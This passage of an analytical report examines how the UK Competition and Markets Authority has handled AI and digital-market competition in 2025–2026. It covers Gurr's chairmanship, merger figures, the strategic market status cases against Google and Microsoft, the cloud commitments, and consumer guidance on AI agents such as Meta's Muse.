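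Gordons' *CMA Responds to DBT's Consultation on Refining the UK's Competition Regime* (2026) reports that the CMA, in its response of 10 March 2026, sided with the government in supporting board committees, with at least half their members drawn from non-executives or outside experts. The CMA objected to one proposal, that changes to its main guidance documents should need ministers' approval.

This reform could matter more than the change of chair. Gurr told MPs that the steer currently has no direct link to the panel's decisions, and that one purpose of the reform is to make decision-makers take it into account. Ministers still could not dictate a verdict, and outside experts would still take part. But the people deciding whether a large AI merger could go ahead would belong to a body that explicitly aims to attract investment, whereas the current panel is deliberately kept separate from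 that aim.

### Gurr's answers to Parliament

Peter Kyle, Reynolds's successor as business secretary, chose Gurr as permanent chair in February 2026. The Business and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, questioned Gurr on 24 February. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, opened with a long list of worries, including that ministers had "effectively removed" Gurr's predecessor. The transcript is in the committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026).

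Byrne asked what would happen if a large investment also made a market more concentrated. Gurr called this a "constrained optimisation problem". He said the CMA should seek as much business investment as possible, subject to two absolute limits: no reduction in competition and no harm to consumers.

Taken literally, that is stricter than the steer, because even an investment worth billions would fail the test if it weakened competition at all. In a mathematical problem the limits are known, but a regulator has to estimate them. If the CMA cannot tell whether an AI partnership will weaken competition in five years' time, Gurr's formula does not specify how much doubt is acceptable, and a preference for investment could decide the matter without anyone admitting to a trade-off. The Labour MP Yuan Yang pointed out that the formula also seems to treat today's level of competition as good enough.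 Gurr said that level was not good enough and that the CMA needed to do more, especially for consumers.

Gurr argued that an elected government should set priorities through the steer, and that independent experts should then decide each case on its merits. He said there had been "absolutely no interference of any kind" in individual decisions during his first year. This division of labour is sensible, but it does not fully answer Bokkerink's warning. A government that can replace a chair partway through a contract has less need to interfere in cases, because the next chair knows that the previous one was replaced.

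Gurr was less convincing on Amazon. He had sold his shares when he became interim chair and said he had no remaining financial links to the company. But when Byrne asked whether he would step aside if the CMA considered Amazon for SMS, he repeatedly said he would decide "case by case". He pointed out that a committee he did not sit on made those decisions, although the board he chairs gives that committee its steer. Byrne told him the perception would be a problem. According to Macfarlanes, Gurr has since reportedly recused himself from any decision to launch an SMS investigation into Amazon. Recusal was the right outcome, and he could have offered it at the hearing.

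The committee found Gurr suitable for the job but criticised how ministers had filled it. The trade site Retail Sector described the recruitment as an open competition, but MPs had only one candidate to consider. The news site openDemocracy quotes the committee as saying this was "not the hallmark of a robust recruitment process", and the department as replying that it did not accept the criticism.

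The committee also asked ministers to state in the steer that the pursuit of growth must not increase concentration, and to make clear that they expected rigorous use of the DMCC Act. The committee's recommendations were not binding. The government confirmed Gurr for a five-year term on 27 February.

### How many mergers did the CMA block?

Byrne told Gurr that the CMA had "vetoed zero mergers" over the past year, for the first time since 2017. That was true of new decisions in calendar year 2025 but wrong for the 12 months before the hearing. The CMA blocked Aramark's purchase of Entier in January 2026, and in September 2025 it reconsidered and confirmed its 2024 decision to prohibit Spreadex's takeover of Sporting Index. Gurr gave the totals as one block in 2024, none in 2025 and one so far in 2026.

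Gurr was right that a move from one to zero and back means very little. The figures for earlier stages are more informative. Macfarlanes reports that in the financial year then under way the CMA opened fewer first-stage merger cases than in any year since the current regime began. The number of deals it sent to in-depth review was close to a record low, as was the number of remedies it accepted instead of such a review.

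Gurr attributed this to demand, saying that the CMA's merger work depends on how many deals companies do, but that is only part of the explanation. British law does not require companies to notify most mergers, so the CMA partly sets its own caseload by deciding which unnotified deals to call in. Parliament had also raised the main turnover threshold in January 2025, which removed some deals from the CMA's jurisdiction. The totals don't show how much each cause contributed. Still, the drop came at the stage where the CMA has most discretion, which is where one would expect the steer to have an effect. The AI partnership cases are poor evidence of that effect because the CMA had closed all of them before the final steer was published.

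### The steer under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. He sacked Reeves and made John Healey chancellor (Ingham, 2026, *Defence rebel Healey handed No 11 in Burnham's shock first move*). He also sacked Kyle and brought back Reynolds as business secretary, adding science to the job (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*). Reynolds, who had accepted Bokkerink's resignation, was again in charge of competition policy.

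Burnham's government initially kept the steer. *Bottleneck Britain*, published by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, called for a new one. It argued that the law was sound and the problem was senior politicians' lack of support for it, and it wanted ministers to state that bold enforcement is good for growth. Bokkerink was among the former CMA figures who shared their reflections with its author, according to the web developer Lawson (2026) in *CMA*. On 7 September Hayter was still working from the 2025 text and said that any replacement was a matter for the government. He quoted the government's response to the IPPR, that it backed the CMA to use its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary". That is more supportive than anything ministers said in January 2025, but it does not change the CMA's instructions.

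The plan to abolish the panel also dates from Starmer's time. His government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026. The bill would give the CMA's board a role in merger and market decisions and limit market reviews to between 18 and 24 months, according to DLA Piper (2026). In July, the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) still described it as a bill the government intended to introduce. Until Parliament passes it, the panel keeps its power over in-depth cases.

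## How has the CMA dealt with AI since the steer?

Most of the CMA's competition work on AI since May 2025 has come under the digital markets regime, the part of the DMCC Act that deals with the most powerful technology firms. The CMA has opened four investigations under this regime, into Google's search business, Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, and Microsoft's business software. The Google search and Microsoft cases are relevant to how people come to use one company's AI rather than another's, though none of the four is specifically about foundation models.

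### From investigation to binding rule

The CMA could not examine Microsoft's influence over OpenAI under merger law because it found no recent change in control. The digital markets regime does not require such a change. Instead, the CMA has nine months to decide whether a firm has strategic market status (SMS).

The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026), which opened the Microsoft case, sets out the tests. The firm's turnover must exceed a threshold, and the activity must have a link to the UK. The firm must have "substantial and entrenched market power", which the CMA has to judge by looking at least five years ahead. It must also have a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses rely on it or it could extend its power into new activities. The five-year forecast is the difficult part for AI,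 since ChatGPT was less than four years old when the Microsoft case began.

Designation does not imply wrongdoing. It allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules meant to secure fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA must consult on each rule and consider whether it is proportionate, but it does not have to prove that the firm has already caused harm. This power suits the warnings of 2024, which were mostly about harm that had not happened yet. The CMA can also make a "pro-competition intervention", but only after a further investigation finds an adverse effect on competition.

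The CMA can also accept a voluntary promise from a firm instead of imposing a conduct requirement. It says it may do so where this would help businesses and consumers sooner than a formal process. The CMA can enforce a conduct requirement if a firm breaks it, but if a firm breaks a promise, the CMA has to start the process of imposing a requirement. If it hasn't designated the firm, it first has to carry out the nine-month designation investigation.

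Apple and Google's mobile platforms were the first big test of this lighter method. The CMA designated both companies in October 2025 and then accepted voluntary commitments on how they distribute apps. At Gurr's hearing before the Business and Trade Committee, Byrne called such commitments "frankly legally meaningless". That slightly overstates the problem, because the CMA can still impose rules on both companies without designating them again. But app developers cannot enforce the commitments in the meantime.

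### Google's AI search and its rivals

The CMA's designation of Google in general search, also in October 2025, covers AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries at the top of a results page) and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. It excludes the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep this under review. The regime can therefore cover a question typed into Google search but not the same question typed into Gemini.

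Publishers object that AI summaries draw on their articles and give readers less reason to visit their sites. News sites that depend on Google for readers can't easily refuse to let it use their work. In January 2026 the CMA proposed rules that would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and require Google to credit the material it did use. The following month, Byrne complained that the CMA had delayed by another 12 months any remedies for Google's relationship with news producers.

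The CMA had proposed that Google ask people in the UK to pick a search service the first time they used an Android phone or Chrome, and once a year after that. On 23 September 2026 it said it planned to let AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity appear among the options. Cardell said people were increasingly using assistants as their search service.

However, no assistant is guaranteed a place. *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the CMA was still consulting on the criteria, which might include technical and security requirements. Koopman's source for the lack of a guarantee was an unnamed person familiar with the plans, but the claim fits the consultation, in which the CMA had yet to define an eligible AI provider. Some criteria are necessary, or any app could demand a place. How strict they are will decide whether the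 plan mainly helps ChatGPT, which needs the help least, or also helps small developers.

The plan seems inconsistent with the designation, because the CMA is prepared to treat ChatGPT as an alternative to Google Search but left Google's own assistant outside the search market it designated. This is defensible because Google can dominate search without dominating assistants, but it will become harder to defend if people stop distinguishing between the two.

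### What the cloud inquiry found

In 2024 the CMA had named its cloud investigation as one practical answer to the problem of access to computing power. The independent group running that investigation reported in July 2025. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) summarises what it found:

- Amazon and Microsoft were the UK's largest cloud providers, each with a share of up to 40% by value, and both had entrenched market power.
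- Customers very rarely switched provider, partly because of technical differences and partly because of egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud.
- Microsoft charged Amazon and Google materially more for key software than it charged customers who ran the same software on Azure.

These findings are firmer than anything in the foundation model reports, because the group concluded that competition was already suffering. They support the CMA's 2024 claim that a few firms hold a strong position in computing power, but they don't show the harm it had predicted, that a cloud owner would withhold computing power from a rival AI developer.

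The group could have ordered remedies itself, but instead recommended that the CMA's board prioritise SMS investigations into both firms' cloud services, because the CMA could adjust rules under the new regime as the market changed.

The board declined, at least for now. On 31 March 2026 the CMA announced that Microsoft and Amazon would lower egress fees and make their clouds work better with others, and that it would review progress in six months. It would instead open an SMS investigation into Microsoft's business software, partly to deal with the licensing problem. Gurr took no part in the decision.

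The CMA's review of 16 October, *Business software and cloud services* (2026), set out what the two firms had delivered and concluded that further actions could be taken to improve choice. On 19 November, eight months after the deal, the CMA was still gathering evidence on what else customers needed. It asked cloud developers about the tools that control who can log in to what, and about Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines.

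### Microsoft and Copilot

The CMA launched the business software investigation on 14 May 2026. It covers five Microsoft products: the Office suite and its companions, Windows for personal computers, Windows Server, the SQL Server database, and security software. Between 20 and 30 million people in UK organisations use the Office suite. The CMA included the Copilot features in applications such as Word and Outlook from the start, but left open how many of Microsoft's other AI products to include.

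The CMA's concerns closely resemble the 2024 warning about routes to customers, with bundling and default settings again prominent. The CMA also worried that Microsoft could use data from across its products to integrate its own services more deeply than rivals can. It noted that AI features that learn from use become more valuable over time, which would strengthen the effect of a default. In 2024 the law firm Cleary Gottlieb had guessed, more or less correctly, that productivity software would be an early priority under the new powers.

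On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports that the CMA found a "strong position" in every area it had examined and attributed this to the barriers customers face when they switch. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that the CMA wants to investigate further before it acts on AI. It will ask whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

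Microsoft (2026) had opposed designation in its response of 4 June. It argued that AI intensifies competition because small teams can now build sophisticated business software. ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users and Google's Gemini over 900 million monthly users, which Microsoft considered incompatible with its power being "entrenched".

Those user numbers show that rivals can build popular assistants without Microsoft's help, which is evidence against the gloomier predictions of 2023 and 2024. But they include a great many consumers, whom the investigation leaves out, and they are weak evidence of whether a rival assistant can work as well as Copilot for an employer that relies on Outlook and Excel. Microsoft says it can, because outside developers get the same connections to Microsoft's software that it uses itself. Microsoft also supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard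 from Anthropic for connecting AI agents to data and tools. The CMA can test Microsoft's claim by comparing what Copilot and a competitor's assistant can access, and it should give the result more weight than the user numbers.

On bundling, Microsoft described Copilot as an optional paid add-on. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) that supported the investigation pointed out that some Microsoft licences include Copilot Chat at no extra charge. Both can be true because Microsoft offers more than one version. The included version matters more for competition, because rivals have to persuade customers to pay for something they already have.

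Microsoft has a better argument against the CMA's suggestion to treat the five products as a single activity, "Microsoft's Business Software Ecosystem". It says they serve different purposes and face different competitors. Its market position varies between them. By the CMA's figures, Windows Server had only 30–40% of operating system use on Azure in the UK in 2024, and Microsoft says Linux runs more than two-thirds of customers' computing cores there. If the CMA groups the products, it could use Microsoft's strength in Office to justify rules for servers, where Microsoft is weaker. The case for grouping them is that customers buy and use them together, and the links between them may keep rivals out.

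Microsoft also rejected the cloud findings as out of date. Google's cloud revenue had grown by 63% in a year and Amazon's by 28%, and Microsoft said this growth was hard to reconcile with the claim that its licensing distorts the market. This is a weak rebuttal, because demand for AI could raise every cloud provider's revenue while customers who need Microsoft's software still pay more to run it elsewhere.

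The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page shows that it published responses to the proposal on 2 December and must make a final decision by 13 February 2027.

### Consumer law for AI agents

The CMA has moved faster on AI agents, systems that act with some independence to carry out tasks for a user. Earlier in 2026 it published guidance for businesses on complying with consumer law when they use agents. The main point was that the ordinary rules apply, so companies have to treat people fairly, avoid misleading them and offer fair terms.

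Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, and the CMA (2026) issued a statement the same day. It had been talking to Meta for several weeks, and Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer. The CMA did not list the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much they matter. It said it would watch how Muse worked in practice and "not hesitate to act".

Under the statement, suppliers must explain what could follow from giving an agent more access or more freedom to act, and must make those settings easy to control. Their terms should not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. In 2023, transparency and accountability were two of the CMA's voluntary principles for foundation models. For consumer products, much of what those principles cover is now required by law, which the CMA can enforce with fines.

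The CMA has shown it will use those powers, though on more familiar problems. Gurr told MPs that in November 2025 the agency had taken enforcement action against eight businesses and sent more than 100 advisory letters, over practices such as drip pricing, where a seller adds unavoidable charges late in a purchase. He also named consumer protection as the area where he wanted more energy. With Muse, the CMA got changes before most people could use the product, which is a good result if the changes were substantial.

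### What became of the 2024 warnings?

The CMA does not appear to have withdrawn its 2024 warnings or published a third full report on foundation models, but the emphasis of its plans has changed. In April 2024, its plans for AI included closer merger scrutiny, a paper on chips and possible use of the digital markets powers. None of the five aims in its strategy for 2026 to 2029 singles out AI. When Gurr described that strategy and the draft annual plan to MPs in February 2026, he focused on business investment, public procurement and the difficulty British start-ups have in growing. The aims are broad enough to include work on foundation models or leave it out, so the CMA's cases are a better guide to how it is dealing with AI.

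In its cases, the CMA still gives almost the same warning about routes to customers, though it now writes about assistants and agents inside workplace software rather than foundation models. In October 2026 it said that "the ability to choose, switch and combine digital services (especially AI)" mattered for resilience and strategic autonomy. The emphasis on choice goes back to the CMA's 2023 principles. The argument about national autonomy is newer, and it fits the steer's interest in the UK economy better than a general complaint about large technology firms would.

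The CMA still pursues its concern about inputs, but more narrowly, through egress fees, interoperability and software licences. It has done least about its concern over partnerships. None of the four SMS investigations covers the contracts between AI developers and the large firms that fund them, and the Microsoft case is about its business software rather than its terms with OpenAI.

### Is the CMA enforcing too little?

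Fifteen months after the regime began, Macfarlanes counted no binding conduct requirements and only one set of drafts out for consultation. It also reported that the CMA's digital markets unit had shrunk since the start of 2025 to around 60 people, compared with a planned 200. Byrne and his colleagues also complained about delay and non-binding promises.

The CMA responds that it wants results quickly and that the law lets it choose the quickest tool. The cloud deal partly supports this. If the CMA had opened SMS investigations the day the inquiry group reported, it could have taken until the end of April 2026 just to decide on designation, and any rules would probably have come later still. Microsoft and Amazon announced changes to egress fees in March. The Microsoft case is also evidence against the idea that the CMA has become lenient with large firms. Macfarlanes notes that the EU's Digital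 Markets Act does not target business software in this way, so the CMA is going further than the EU here.

But the quick route left out the hardest problem, Microsoft's licensing, which the inquiry group found in July 2025 harmed competition. The CMA cannot impose a conduct requirement on the licensing until it designates Microsoft, which may not happen until February 2027. Action on the cloud promises could also be delayed. If they prove inadequate and the CMA opens an investigation into cloud services in December 2026, it could take until September 2027 to decide on designation, more than two years after the group recommended an investigation. Macfarlanes adds that without designation, competitors and customers have no formal standing in the talks, and nobody has a statutory duty to monitor the outcome.

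Macfarlanes suggests that pressure from ministers and a shortage of staff may explain the CMA's caution. The CMA has regulated flexibly and collaboratively, as the steer asked, but a unit of about 60 people might have preferred negotiation anyway. Accepting companies' promises saves the unit from drafting rules and defending them in court, though the same small staff still has to check that Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft keep their promises.
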